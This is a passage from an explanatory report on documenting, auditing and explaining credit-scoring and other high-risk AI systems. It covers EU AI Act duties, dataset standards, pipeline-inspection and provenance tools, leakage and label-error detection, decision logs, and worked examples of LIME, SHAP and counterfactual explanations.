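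According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only systems listed in Annex III that can be subject to outside assessment. A credit-scoring or welfare model would therefore reach the market without an outsider checking its datasheet against its data.

The provider must demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already in use. The instructions for use give a deployer information about the training data, but only "when appropriate". The refused loan applicant has no access to the file, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the decision, not the dataset.

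### When the duties begin

Articles 10 and 11 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Less than a week before that date, the amending regulation moved it. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The signed text sets these dates:

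| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems in private use have no final deadline for compliance. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the whole model line counts as old if the provider supplied even one unit before then. A bank that launches a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without writing the file. The recital on this exemption doesn't mention retraining on new data, so providers and regulators may well disagree about whether that changes the design. Until the duties apply, the main legal pressure to keep records about people's data comes from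 the GDPR.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, the provider must list the main datasets and types of source, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content taken. A publisher can use the summary to see whether a company scraped its site heavily, but nobody can use it to look up a particular article or person.

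California passed a similar law, AB 2013, in 2024. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and when the data were collected. The law does not prescribe a template, name an enforcement agency, or set a penalty of its own. The AI company xAI sued a few days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

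Neither law would help someone refused credit on the basis of a conventional credit model, because such a model is neither general-purpose nor generative. The detailed documentation for conventional credit models goes to the authorities, while the public summaries cover models trained on so much data that a summary can include little about any one record.

### Standards for datasets

Companies have looked to technical standards to work out what counts as "sufficiently representative". ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published the first four parts of ISO/IEC 5259 in 2024 and a fifth in 2025. The series defines characteristics of data quality for machine learning, such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and ways to measure them. It also sets requirements for managing quality from a dataset's planning to its disposal, and assigns oversight to senior management.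 It mostly leaves organisations to choose their own thresholds, so a company can follow it and still use data that a regulator finds inadequate.

In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act. One draft covers the quality and governance of datasets and another the management of bias. These standards could carry more legal weight than the international series. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A provider that has no such standard to apply must describe in detail in the technical file how it meets the requirements. The late arrival of the standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

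For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Eleven raised the lack of standards specific to trustworthy AI. Three thought ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted technical tests of running systems. Two described financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance, which would undermine even a well-written standard.

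### Records made for the audit

Between April and December 2025, Wang, Groth and two co-authors interviewed 14 people in the EU about data quality and regulation to learn how companies keep such records in practice. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four had legal or compliance roles in auditing. The interviewers also described hypothetical situations, including a promising dataset of unclear origin and an approaching audit, and asked what participants' teams would realistically do.

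The technical and legal teams often each assumed the other was responsible. One data analyst recalled that the technical team had expected the lawyers to review certain procedures, while the lawyers believed the technical team was handling them. Both teams wanted to be involved earlier, not only at the end. They also understood the same words differently, so both could sign a datasheet calling the data accurate and mean different things. To lawyers, accurate data meant correct records about individuals, while engineers judged accuracy by statistical patterns in the processed table.

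Several participants said their teams tried to reconstruct the history of their data only after a failure or when a regulator asked for evidence. One engineer's team drew lineage diagrams only "when something goes wrong", and drew them by hand and incompletely. A data scientist at a bank joked that recreating a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". The same person spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. Documentation was scattered across code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and teams discovered during audits that the versions did not match.

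Participants disagreed about the dataset of unclear origin. Several would have blocked it until someone established how its makers had collected it and on what legal basis. One admitted that the team might run experiments anyway "just to see if it helps". A record written after a successful experiment has a different purpose from one written before, because by then the team has a reason to find the dataset acceptable.

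The participants came from professional networks and events, and the sample skewed towards large companies. The researchers relied on what participants chose to report and couldn't inspect any internal systems. The study therefore can't show how common these failures are, but people who work with compliance have little reason to invent them. McCormack and colleagues heard similar accounts. Of their 15 interviewees, 10 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and 10 said they had to trust other companies' compliance without proof.

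### What would make a record checkable

Most of the people Wang and Groth interviewed documented their data because they feared audits and fines. For them, accountability led to documentation, whereas advocates of documentation often assume the reverse. Without outside pressure, a company that knows its label is poor gains little by recording this. Even an honest record goes out of date when engineers change the pipeline and nobody updates the document.

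One remedy is to tie each record to an exact file. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend storing cryptographic hashes or digital signatures at various points in the data's history. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. If a datasheet includes the hash of the training table, an auditor can recompute the hash from the table and confirm that the datasheet refers to that exact version. A signature also identifies who vouches for the file.

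The authors, who work at the software company Red Hat, call the result an "immutable record", but that is true only if someone outside the company holds a copy. Otherwise the company could alter the table, compute a new hash and rewrite the datasheet. A hash also can't reveal that a record was false from the start, so the default wrongly attributed to the refused applicant would pass every such check.

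An auditor can find false entries by comparing the data with something the writer of the record doesn't control, such as the lender's original paperwork. This doesn't require checking every row. Suppose a datasheet states that all the labels are correct when 3% are wrong. If the auditor draws 200 rows at random from a large table and traces each to its source, the probability of finding no error is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The test works only if somebody kept the raw data, so the datasheet question about them is very important. It also depends on the source documents being right. Rotterdam's investigators could have disagreed about what counted as an irregularity, and tracing rows to their sources would not have revealed this.

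Automation helps with drift because software that logs each step as it runs doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want to replace much human-written documentation with machine-readable records, whereas Gebru and colleagues feared that automation would stop people from thinking. These positions can be reconciled, because software can log that a script removed 4,000 rows, but a person still has to explain why the bank thought that was acceptable. Each explanation should carry a name and a date, and someone should review it whenever the script changes.

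The AI Act requires the provider to demonstrate compliance on request. If an authority instead had to prove that the data were bad, a company might do better to keep no records. Under the Act, a bank that can't say how borrowers entered its training table has failed its duty even if the table is sound. The GDPR already places a similar burden on controllers of personal data.

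## Checking how data change on the way to the model

A datasheet describes how its writers cleaned the data. The cleaning code is better evidence, because anyone who can run it on the original data can count the rows before and after each step. These counts often show that routine processing changed who was in the data, although nobody had decided that it should.

### How a group shrinks

Suppose a bank wants to train a loan model on 10,000 past applicants who received loans. Of these, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, which might be people who recently moved to the country. Engineers join the list to a credit bureau's file and keep only the people who appear in both. They then drop every row that is missing an income figure.

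| Step | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Join, which keeps 95% of A and 60% of B | 7,600 | 1,200 | 13.6% |
| Dropping rows without income, which removes 5% of A and 25% of B | 7,220 | 900 | 11.1% |

Neither step mentions the group, yet together they remove 55% of B and just under 10% of A.

A smaller share doesn't prove that the model will treat B badly. If the remaining 900 were a random sample of B, the model's estimates for B would be less precise but not skewed. However, all 900 have a credit file and a recorded income, so they probably resemble group A more than the 1,100 who were dropped do. The bank will still receive applications from people like those 1,100, but it will have no evidence of how they repay. Its accuracy tests won't reveal the problem if the test data went through the same two steps.

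The alternatives also have drawbacks. The engineers could keep everyone in the join and leave missing credit fields blank, then fill in missing incomes with the most common value. This keeps every row but makes up some of the data, and if most recorded incomes belong to group A, members of B whose incomes are missing will be given A's typical income. If the group column also has gaps, filling them with the most common group will record some members of B as members of A. Someone at the bank has to choose between these options and be able to defend the choice.

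Much research on fairness leaves out data preparation. According to Schelter, Guha and Grafberger (2024) in *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines*, academic studies typically start from an already prepared dataset, whereas real pipelines combine and filter several raw sources.

### Finding the step responsible

In *mlinspect* (2021), Grafberger, Guha and colleagues present a tool that looks for such losses in existing Python code. It works in four steps:

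1. An engineer runs the script through mlinspect and names the groups to watch. The tool intercepts calls to two popular data libraries, pandas and scikit-learn, and builds a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow shows data passing from one operation to the next.
2. It attaches lineage to every row. When a join combines applicant p1 with credit record c1, the new row carries both identifiers. A row can also carry its group as a hidden note, so the tool can still count groups after the script has deleted the group column.
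3. It compares each group's share before and after every operation.
4. If a share falls by more than a set threshold, it marks the operation in the graph and highlights the line of code responsible.

The measure in step 3 is the relative change, (share after − share before) / share before. The developers used a threshold of −0.3 in a worked example. At that threshold, the bank's join would trigger a warning, because B's share falls from 20% to 13.6%, a relative change of −0.32. Dropping the rows without income would not, because the change from 13.6% to 11.1% is −0.19. If the same total loss had been spread evenly over three steps, each change would have been about −0.18, and the engineer would have seen no warning even though B's share had fallen by 45%. Grafberger, Groth and Schelter (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"*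 that mlinspect only screens operations one at a time. A bank could partly make up for this by also comparing the first table with the last.

mlinspect's developers tested the tool on six people with experience in data science or related fields. After about half an hour of introduction, each participant received two pipelines, one with two planted errors and the other with one. All six completed both tasks within half an hour. But they came from the researchers' professional networks and had just watched a demonstration of the same kind of error, and there was no comparison group working without the tool. The result therefore shows that people can learn mlinspect quickly, but not how many errors it would catch in ordinary work.

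The computing time the checks add grows in proportion to the number of rows. The first version, written in plain Python, was slow. A faster experimental version took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long as the unchecked operation on a million rows, which is acceptable for a bank that trains a model a few times a year.

A person still has to interpret a warning. In the developers' demonstration, a script keeps only patients from certain counties, which changes the racial make-up of the data because race and county are correlated. Users can correct the shares by adding another county to the filter, but whether they should depends on why the filter was there. If the hospital treats patients only from the original counties, the added rows improve the racial shares but make the data less relevant. Another check in mlinspect searches the model's inputs for forbidden columns such as race or gender,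 but it goes by column name, so it would not have flagged Rotterdam's language variables.

### Rerunning the pipeline with one change

To find out whether the fall in B's share affected anyone's score, the bank's engineers can change the step, retrain the model and compare the results. *mlwhatif* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2023) automates this. The engineer supplies the script and chooses a question, such as what would happen if the pipeline filtered the data differently. The tool extracts the graph of operations and applies "patches" to it, which can alter a column of input data, remove or replace an operation, or substitute another model. It then runs the variants and reports how each change affected accuracy or a measure of fairness.

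The bank could use mlwhatif to replace the step that drops rows without income with one that fills in the missing values. If the share of reliable borrowers in group B whom the model would refuse then fell from 30% to 20%, the bank would have evidence that an apparently harmless line of code had led the model to refuse some of them. The developers name dropping incomplete rows, `dropna` in pandas, as a possible source of bias. The comparison is fair only if the bank tests both variants on the same applicants, including those the original script would have dropped.

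Rerunning a pipeline dozens of times takes a lot of computation, so when several variants share work, mlwhatif does it only once. *Automating and Optimizing Data-Centric What-If Analyses on Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) tested this with four kinds of analysis on more than 60 pipelines and reports that it was up to 13 times faster than running the variants one after another. That figure measures speed, not whether the analyses find the right problems.

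Both tools depend on someone choosing to use them. *Proactively Screening Machine Learning Pipelines with ArgusEyes* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a third tool, which screens a pipeline for leakage, label errors and fairness violations. Engineers can add it to continuous integration, the automatic tests that many software teams run whenever the code changes. ArgusEyes also stores data from each run, so a manager could later find out which version of the script passed and when.

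Grafberger and colleagues find that all three tools still require the engineer to know which problems to look for. To address this, they propose the "shadow pipeline", a hidden variant that runs in the background, looks for problems and tests possible repairs. In a trial on 1,000 synthetic social media posts, reusing earlier results made these variants up to 38 times faster to compute, or 55 times when a model that needed less computation replaced the real one. *mlidea* (2025), by Grafberger, Groth and Schelter, later presented a working library. One of the trial's repairs flipped the labels that seemed most likely to be wrong and measured whether accuracy improved. In a loan dataset, that would mean changing the record of whether a person repaid, and better accuracy alone would not justify it.

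### Keeping the history of every row

An engineer fixing a script needs the data's lineage for only a few hours, while a regulator may ask for it years later. Researchers have built different systems for these two needs.

*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) describes software that records the history of individual cells in PROV, the W3C provenance format, and stores it in a database. The software infers the kind of change made at each step by comparing the table before and after, so it can handle previously unseen operations. It also records deletions, so an auditor could find out which step removed a particular applicant. The final training table can't show this because the applicant is no longer in it.

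This detail takes up a lot of memory. Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, store only the links between input rows and output rows, plus a short code showing which columns each step used. They compared their method with that of Chapman and colleagues on three pipelines:

| Pipeline | Input rows | Belhajjame and colleagues | Chapman and colleagues |
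|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 1,000 | 0.36 MB | 187 MB |
| Criminal reoffending | 7,214 | 3.5 MB | 219 MB |
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 10.4 MB | 4,012 MB |

Recording the links took less than two seconds in each case, and most queries took milliseconds. Someone could use such a record to check that every row in the training table came from a person who had consented, or to count women in the final table when only the original table recorded gender. But the system keeps its records in working memory because its designers built it for pipelines still under development. A bank would have to save the records if it wanted to use them to answer a complaint three years later.

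### Leakage between training and test data

Developers estimate a model's accuracy by testing it on cases they kept out of training. Leakage occurs when the model receives information it should not have, which makes the test too easy. Managers may then approve a model based on an accuracy figure it will never reach in use.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than older statistical ones. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did little better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Their survey collected fields where someone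 had already found leakage, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, let alone in banks.

They describe eight types of leakage in three broad families, which suggest the following checks for a loan model:

1. Look for the same case on both sides. Engineers often copy rare cases, such as defaults, to balance the data. If they make five copies of each and then put a random 20% of rows in the test set, the chance that a test copy has no twin in training is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model can recognise nearly every one. With lineage, software can trace each row to its original and report any original that appears in both sets.
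2. Check where each step got its numbers. If a script fills in missing incomes with an average, it should calculate that average from the training rows alone. The graph of operations shows whether test rows entered the calculation.
3. Ask when each input became known. The number of reminder letters sent to a borrower predicts default very well, but no such letters exist when the person applies.
4. Compare the test set with future use. A bank that will score next year's applicants should test on loans made after those in the training data, and it should keep one person's loans from appearing on both sides.

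Software can do most of the first two checks, but the others require someone who understands lending and knows when staff fill in each field.

In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) built a detector that looks for leakage in code without running it. They applied it to more than 100,000 public notebooks, documents in which data scientists mix code with notes, and found that leakage was widespread. Many public notebooks are exercises or experiments, so leakage may be less common in systems that reach customers. But because the detector doesn't need the data, it is useful to a reviewer who is allowed to see the script but not the borrowers' records.

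### Estimating which labels are wrong

Tracing sampled rows back to their source documents finds wrong labels but takes time. Confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) set out in *Confident Learning*, suggests where to look first. For a loan dataset with the labels "repaid" and "defaulted", it works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to estimate probabilities for the part left out, and repeat until every borrower has an estimate from a model that never saw their label.
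2. Set a threshold for each label. For "repaid", this is the average probability of repayment among borrowers with that label, say 0.9. For "defaulted", it is the average probability of default among those with that label, say 0.6.
3. Flag a borrower whose probability for the other label reaches that label's threshold. Someone recorded as "defaulted" with a 0.95 probability of repayment is a suspect. Someone with a 0.8 probability is not, although the model considers repayment more likely.
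4. Count the flagged cases in each direction, which gives an estimate of how often "repaid" has become "defaulted" and the reverse.
5. Rank the suspects and have a person check them against the original documents.

Separate thresholds account for a model that tends to be more confident about one label than the other. The theory behind the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. This assumption would fail if, for example, a lender mixed up borrowers with common surnames more often than others.

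In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, then asked people to review the flagged items. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of them as errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. About half of the flagged items were therefore correctly labelled. A bank that deleted or flipped every flagged record would damage good data. The records it lost would tend to be those of people who had repaid or defaulted against expectation, which a model could use to correct its predictions.

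This method cannot detect a label that is wrong in the same way everywhere. Rotterdam recorded honest mistakes as "yes fraud" throughout its data, so a model trained on those labels would reproduce the error, and no single row would stand out.

Automatic data cleaning can also make a model less fair. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 26,000 model evaluations on five datasets. In most cases cleaning made no significant difference, but when it did, it was more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. Engineers should therefore test how a cleaning step affects each group before they adopt it, as they would any other change to the pipeline.

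### Logging each decision

These checks concern the data used for training. Once the model is in use, each new application goes through similar processing, and engineers can check the resulting data with "data unit tests". In Deequ, an open-source library from Amazon, they write rules for valid data, such as that every applicant has a unique number and nobody has a negative number of children. If a batch fails, the pipeline can stop and an engineer can investigate. Such tests catch impossible values, but they don't catch a default that belongs to somebody else with the same name, because that value is possible.

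To investigate that kind of error, the bank needs a log that connects the data to the decision. Here is what an entry for the refused applicant might contain:

| Part of the log | Example | What someone could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Hash of the credit file received on 3 March | Whether the false default was already in the bureau's file |
| Model version | Model 7.2, processing script 4 | Whether the bank can reproduce the score |
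| Input | The values after processing, including "previous default: 1" | Whether the script altered anything |
| Output | Score 0.58, cut-off 0.60, main reason "previous default" | What the loan officer saw |
| Human action | Officer 117 opened the case at 10:42 and refused at 10:44, no comment | Who decided, and whether they gave a reason |

All five parts need a shared case number. Many organisations probably hold most of this information already, but in separate systems that nobody can match up afterwards. With the parts joined, the bank could answer a complaint and, if the bureau corrected its file, find every other decision that relied on the faulty version. The log still can't show whether the officer thought about the case, only that they took two minutes and wrote nothing.

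Article 12 of the AI Act requires less than this. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the article does not explicitly require a record of the data version or of what the loan officer did.

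Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Six months could be too short for an applicant who discovers the false default a year later. But a full decision log is a large store of personal data, so the GDPR requires the bank to justify how long it keeps the log. For credit scoring, these duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

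### Turning legal duties into automatic tests

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose checking compliance the way software teams check for faults. They translated Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with some related duties, into 43 tests that a program runs before release and during use. Each test passes or fails and leaves a record tied to its article. Seven tests cover Article 12 and check, among other things, whether the logs are complete, whether anyone could alter them unnoticed, and whether entries about the same request share an identifier. The proposal is for generative systems, but these logging tests would suit a credit model equally well.

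The law often gives no number to test against. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. For this, Paul and Nandy set the pass mark at

max(outside minimum, level the provider claimed − tolerated drop).

If a provider claimed that its system withstands 95% of attacks, tolerated a drop of 3 percentage points and used 90% as the external minimum, the system would have to withstand 92%. All three numbers go into the record with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This improves on a threshold hidden in a script. But a provider that claims less faces a lower threshold, down to the external minimum, so it matters who sets that minimum. Until harmonised standards exist, the provider would have to choose a published benchmark itself.

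Paul and Nandy tried the tests on two company systems. One was a chatbot for regulated advice, which they classed as high-risk under creditworthiness. A manual audit by lawyers and engineers had taken 72 hours and confirmed eight problems. The automatic tests found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. One problem was that a third of the 42,000 question-and-answer pairs the company had used to adapt the model came from a contractor with no documented quality process. Another was that the system's randomness setting was not logged, so if the system gave two customers contradictory advice, nobody could later trace the difference.

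The saving in labour is plausible, since most of an audit is gathering evidence. Agreement with the manual audit is only limited support for the tests, because both could have missed the same problem and two systems are a small sample. The tests also depend on the developers' reading of the law. Paul and Nandy accept this, and warn that passing shows only that a system meets the criteria someone has encoded.

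A program can verify that a document exists, that a file matches its hash, that a log entry has no empty fields or that a measured rate exceeds a declared one. It could flag the contractor's data because the field for the quality process was empty. If the contractor had typed "reviewed by experts" there, the check would have passed whether or not the review took place. A program also could not decide whether "fell 90 days behind" is a fair definition of a bad borrower. Both questions still need a person with the authority to reject the answer.

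### Where the checks stop

The inspection tools mlinspect and mlwhatif recognise only certain code. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, explains that they rely on pipelines written in a declarative style, in which the programmer names a standard operation such as a join and leaves the details to the library. mlinspect leaves any operation it doesn't recognise out of the graph and continues running. If it gives no warnings, the harmful step may simply be in code it skipped, so a reviewer should ask for a list of unrecognised steps. The tools can also become outdated, and Belhajjame and colleagues could not get mlinspect to run on Python 3.13.2.

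Even a tool that recognises every operation can't count a group's members if the data don't record who belongs to the group. In Rotterdam, mlinspect could not have reported a change in the share of migrants unless the city had first linked its welfare data to the population register.

Purchased data arrive with part of their history missing. The bank's graph begins with the bureau's extract, so if the bureau has already removed people with short credit histories, the first count will show nothing unusual. Comparing the extract with the bank's own customer list might reveal the gap, but only the bureau can explain it. A company that builds on somebody else's language model has the same problem. Paul and Nandy have the company document the data it adds, but for the original training data they check only that the provider has published the required summary in machine-readable form.

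Even a perfect record of the address, collection date and filtering of every page of web text would not establish that the developer was allowed to collect it. That depends on other facts, such as whether the site's owner had opted out of text and data mining under EU copyright law, and whether there was a legal basis for processing the personal data on the page. Lineage can only help a court or regulator identify the pages in dispute.

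## How explanations of a single output are computed

The log entry for the refused applicant listed "previous default" as the main reason for the score. If the bank's model is a table of points, an employee can read that reason off the table. If the model consists of hundreds of decision trees, software has to work out the reason afterwards, usually by changing the applicant's details, running the model again and recording how the score changes. LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors are four common methods, and they can produce different reasons for the same score.

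An invented model small enough to check by hand shows why. A bank scores applicants with

f = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab

where a is 1 for people with a stable income and b is 1 for people with no arrears (overdue payments). Otherwise each is 0. The last term adds 0.3 only for people who have both. The bank approves scores above 0.5.

| Stable income (a) | No arrears (b) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
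| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

The applicant has no stable income and no arrears, so the score is 0.3.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply around any one case, much as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME works as follows:

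1. Describe the case using features that people understand, such as whether a word appears in a text, even if the model itself uses something more obscure.
2. Make many altered copies of the case and run them through the model.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Close copies count for more.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

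The bank's model has only four possible cases, so sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the applicant's own record gets a weight of 1, records that differ in one input get 1/2, and the record that differs in both gets 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is then g = 0.133 + 0.5a + 0.2b. According to this explanation, a stable income would add 0.5 to the score.

For this applicant it would actually add 0.6. The fitted model also gives 0.633, enough for approval, to someone with a stable income and arrears, whom the bank would refuse. The coefficients also depend on the width. They are 0.45 and 0.25 if all four records count equally, and they approach 0.6 and 0.1 as the width shrinks. The applicant's file doesn't determine which width is right.

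Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the case and showing users the result. A bank that relies on LIME could record that result in its decision log.

LIME can still reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. The same paper examined a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who read a few explanations could see that the model had learned a quirk of the dataset.

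### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the inputs are the team members, and they divide up the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

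where F is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others come from a reference group.

In words, the software reveals the applicant's details one at a time and records how much the average score changes when it reveals input i. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

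Suppose the reference group is a population in which a and b are independent and each equals 1 half the time. Its mean score is 0.475. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Effect of revealing a = 0 | Effect of revealing b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.475 to 0.25, or −0.225 | 0.25 to 0.3, or +0.05 |
| b first | 0.6 to 0.3, or −0.3 | 0.475 to 0.6, or +0.125 |
| Average | −0.2625 | +0.0875 |

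The two averages are the SHAP values. They add up to −0.175, which is the applicant's 0.3 minus 0.475. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and the LIME result above lacks it. They also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. They show that only Shapley values satisfy both properties and the technical condition that missing inputs get a share of zero.

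The number of sets doubles with each added input. Rotterdam's 315 variables would produce more than 10⁹⁴ sets, so software samples them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but uses weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

### Choosing the reference group

The calculation can't start until someone has chosen whom to compare the applicant with. The applicant and the model are the same in every row of this table:

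| Reference group | Its score | Income (a) | Arrears (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 0.475 | −0.2625 | +0.0875 |
| Stable income, no arrears | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Stable income, arrears | 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| No stable income, arrears | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but each compares the applicant with a different group. Compared with people who have both advantages, the applicant was refused entirely because of income, but compared with people who have neither, income made no difference, and the bank would have nothing negative to put in a refusal letter. The population figures average the results over all four types of person, including people identical to the applicant, for whom both values are 0.

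Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that such differences make the claim of a unique solution meaningless. This is a little too strong, since the theorem guarantees one answer once someone has defined v. But the theorem doesn't specify how to define v, and the definition can change which reason ranks first. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they define v, and none scored best on every technical measure.

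The software also needs a rule for filling in the details it has not yet revealed. Suppose the bank's file includes a district code that the model never uses, but that is 1 for exactly the people with a stable income. If the software fills in hidden details without regard to the revealed ones, the district code correctly gets a SHAP value of 0. If it fills in details typical of people who share the revealed ones, revealing the district code also reveals the income, so the two get −0.125 each.

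Some developers prefer the latter rule because it avoids testing the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The rule suits a study of patterns in the data but not a letter refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that US credit rules require the reasons given to "relate only to those factors actually scored".

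The way engineers code an input can change its Shapley value. In one example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the reference is a record with every input at zero. Recoding gender changes the value for being male from 0 to −10, although the predictions stay the same. Using the average record as the reference avoids this. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) find that the most important input and the sign of a value can depend on whether the software explains a probability, its log-odds or the final yes-or-no output.

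The right reference group depends on what someone wants to know. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that epidemiologists would rarely compare a man of 74 with the general population. Comparing him with other older men shows what sets him apart from people like himself. For audits of hiring software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends using the advantaged group as the reference rather than the average candidate, because the auditor wants to know whether a candidate would have done better as a member of that group.

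A refused borrower probably wants to know what separated them from people who were approved. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tries two reference groups of approved applicants, one drawn broadly from those who narrowly passed and one limited to those most like the person refused. According to the paper, the calculation can't establish that either group is appropriate, and recalibrating the model can change who counts as having narrowly passed. The same applicant could therefore receive different reasons after a routine update.

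Someone at the bank should therefore be accountable for the choice of reference group. The bank should record which group it used, when it drew that group, how the software filled in hidden details, which output the software explained, and who approved these choices and why. Otherwise an employee could try several groups and keep the one that produced the most convenient reasons, and nobody reading the letter could tell.

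### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a case, the software looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

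λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real record x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

In the invented model, the applicant would be approved only if a alone changed to 1, which gives a score of 0.9. Changing b alone gives 0.2 and changing both gives 0.5, neither of which is above the cut-off. The statement "with a stable income, you would have been approved" needs no reference group.

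Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision requires a measure of distance. If an applicant could obtain a loan either by earning £15,000 more or by paying off £4,000 of debt, paying off the debt is the smaller change in pounds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically differ on that input. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and £1,000 for debt, the income change counts as 1.5 and the debt change as 4, so the explanation would mention income.

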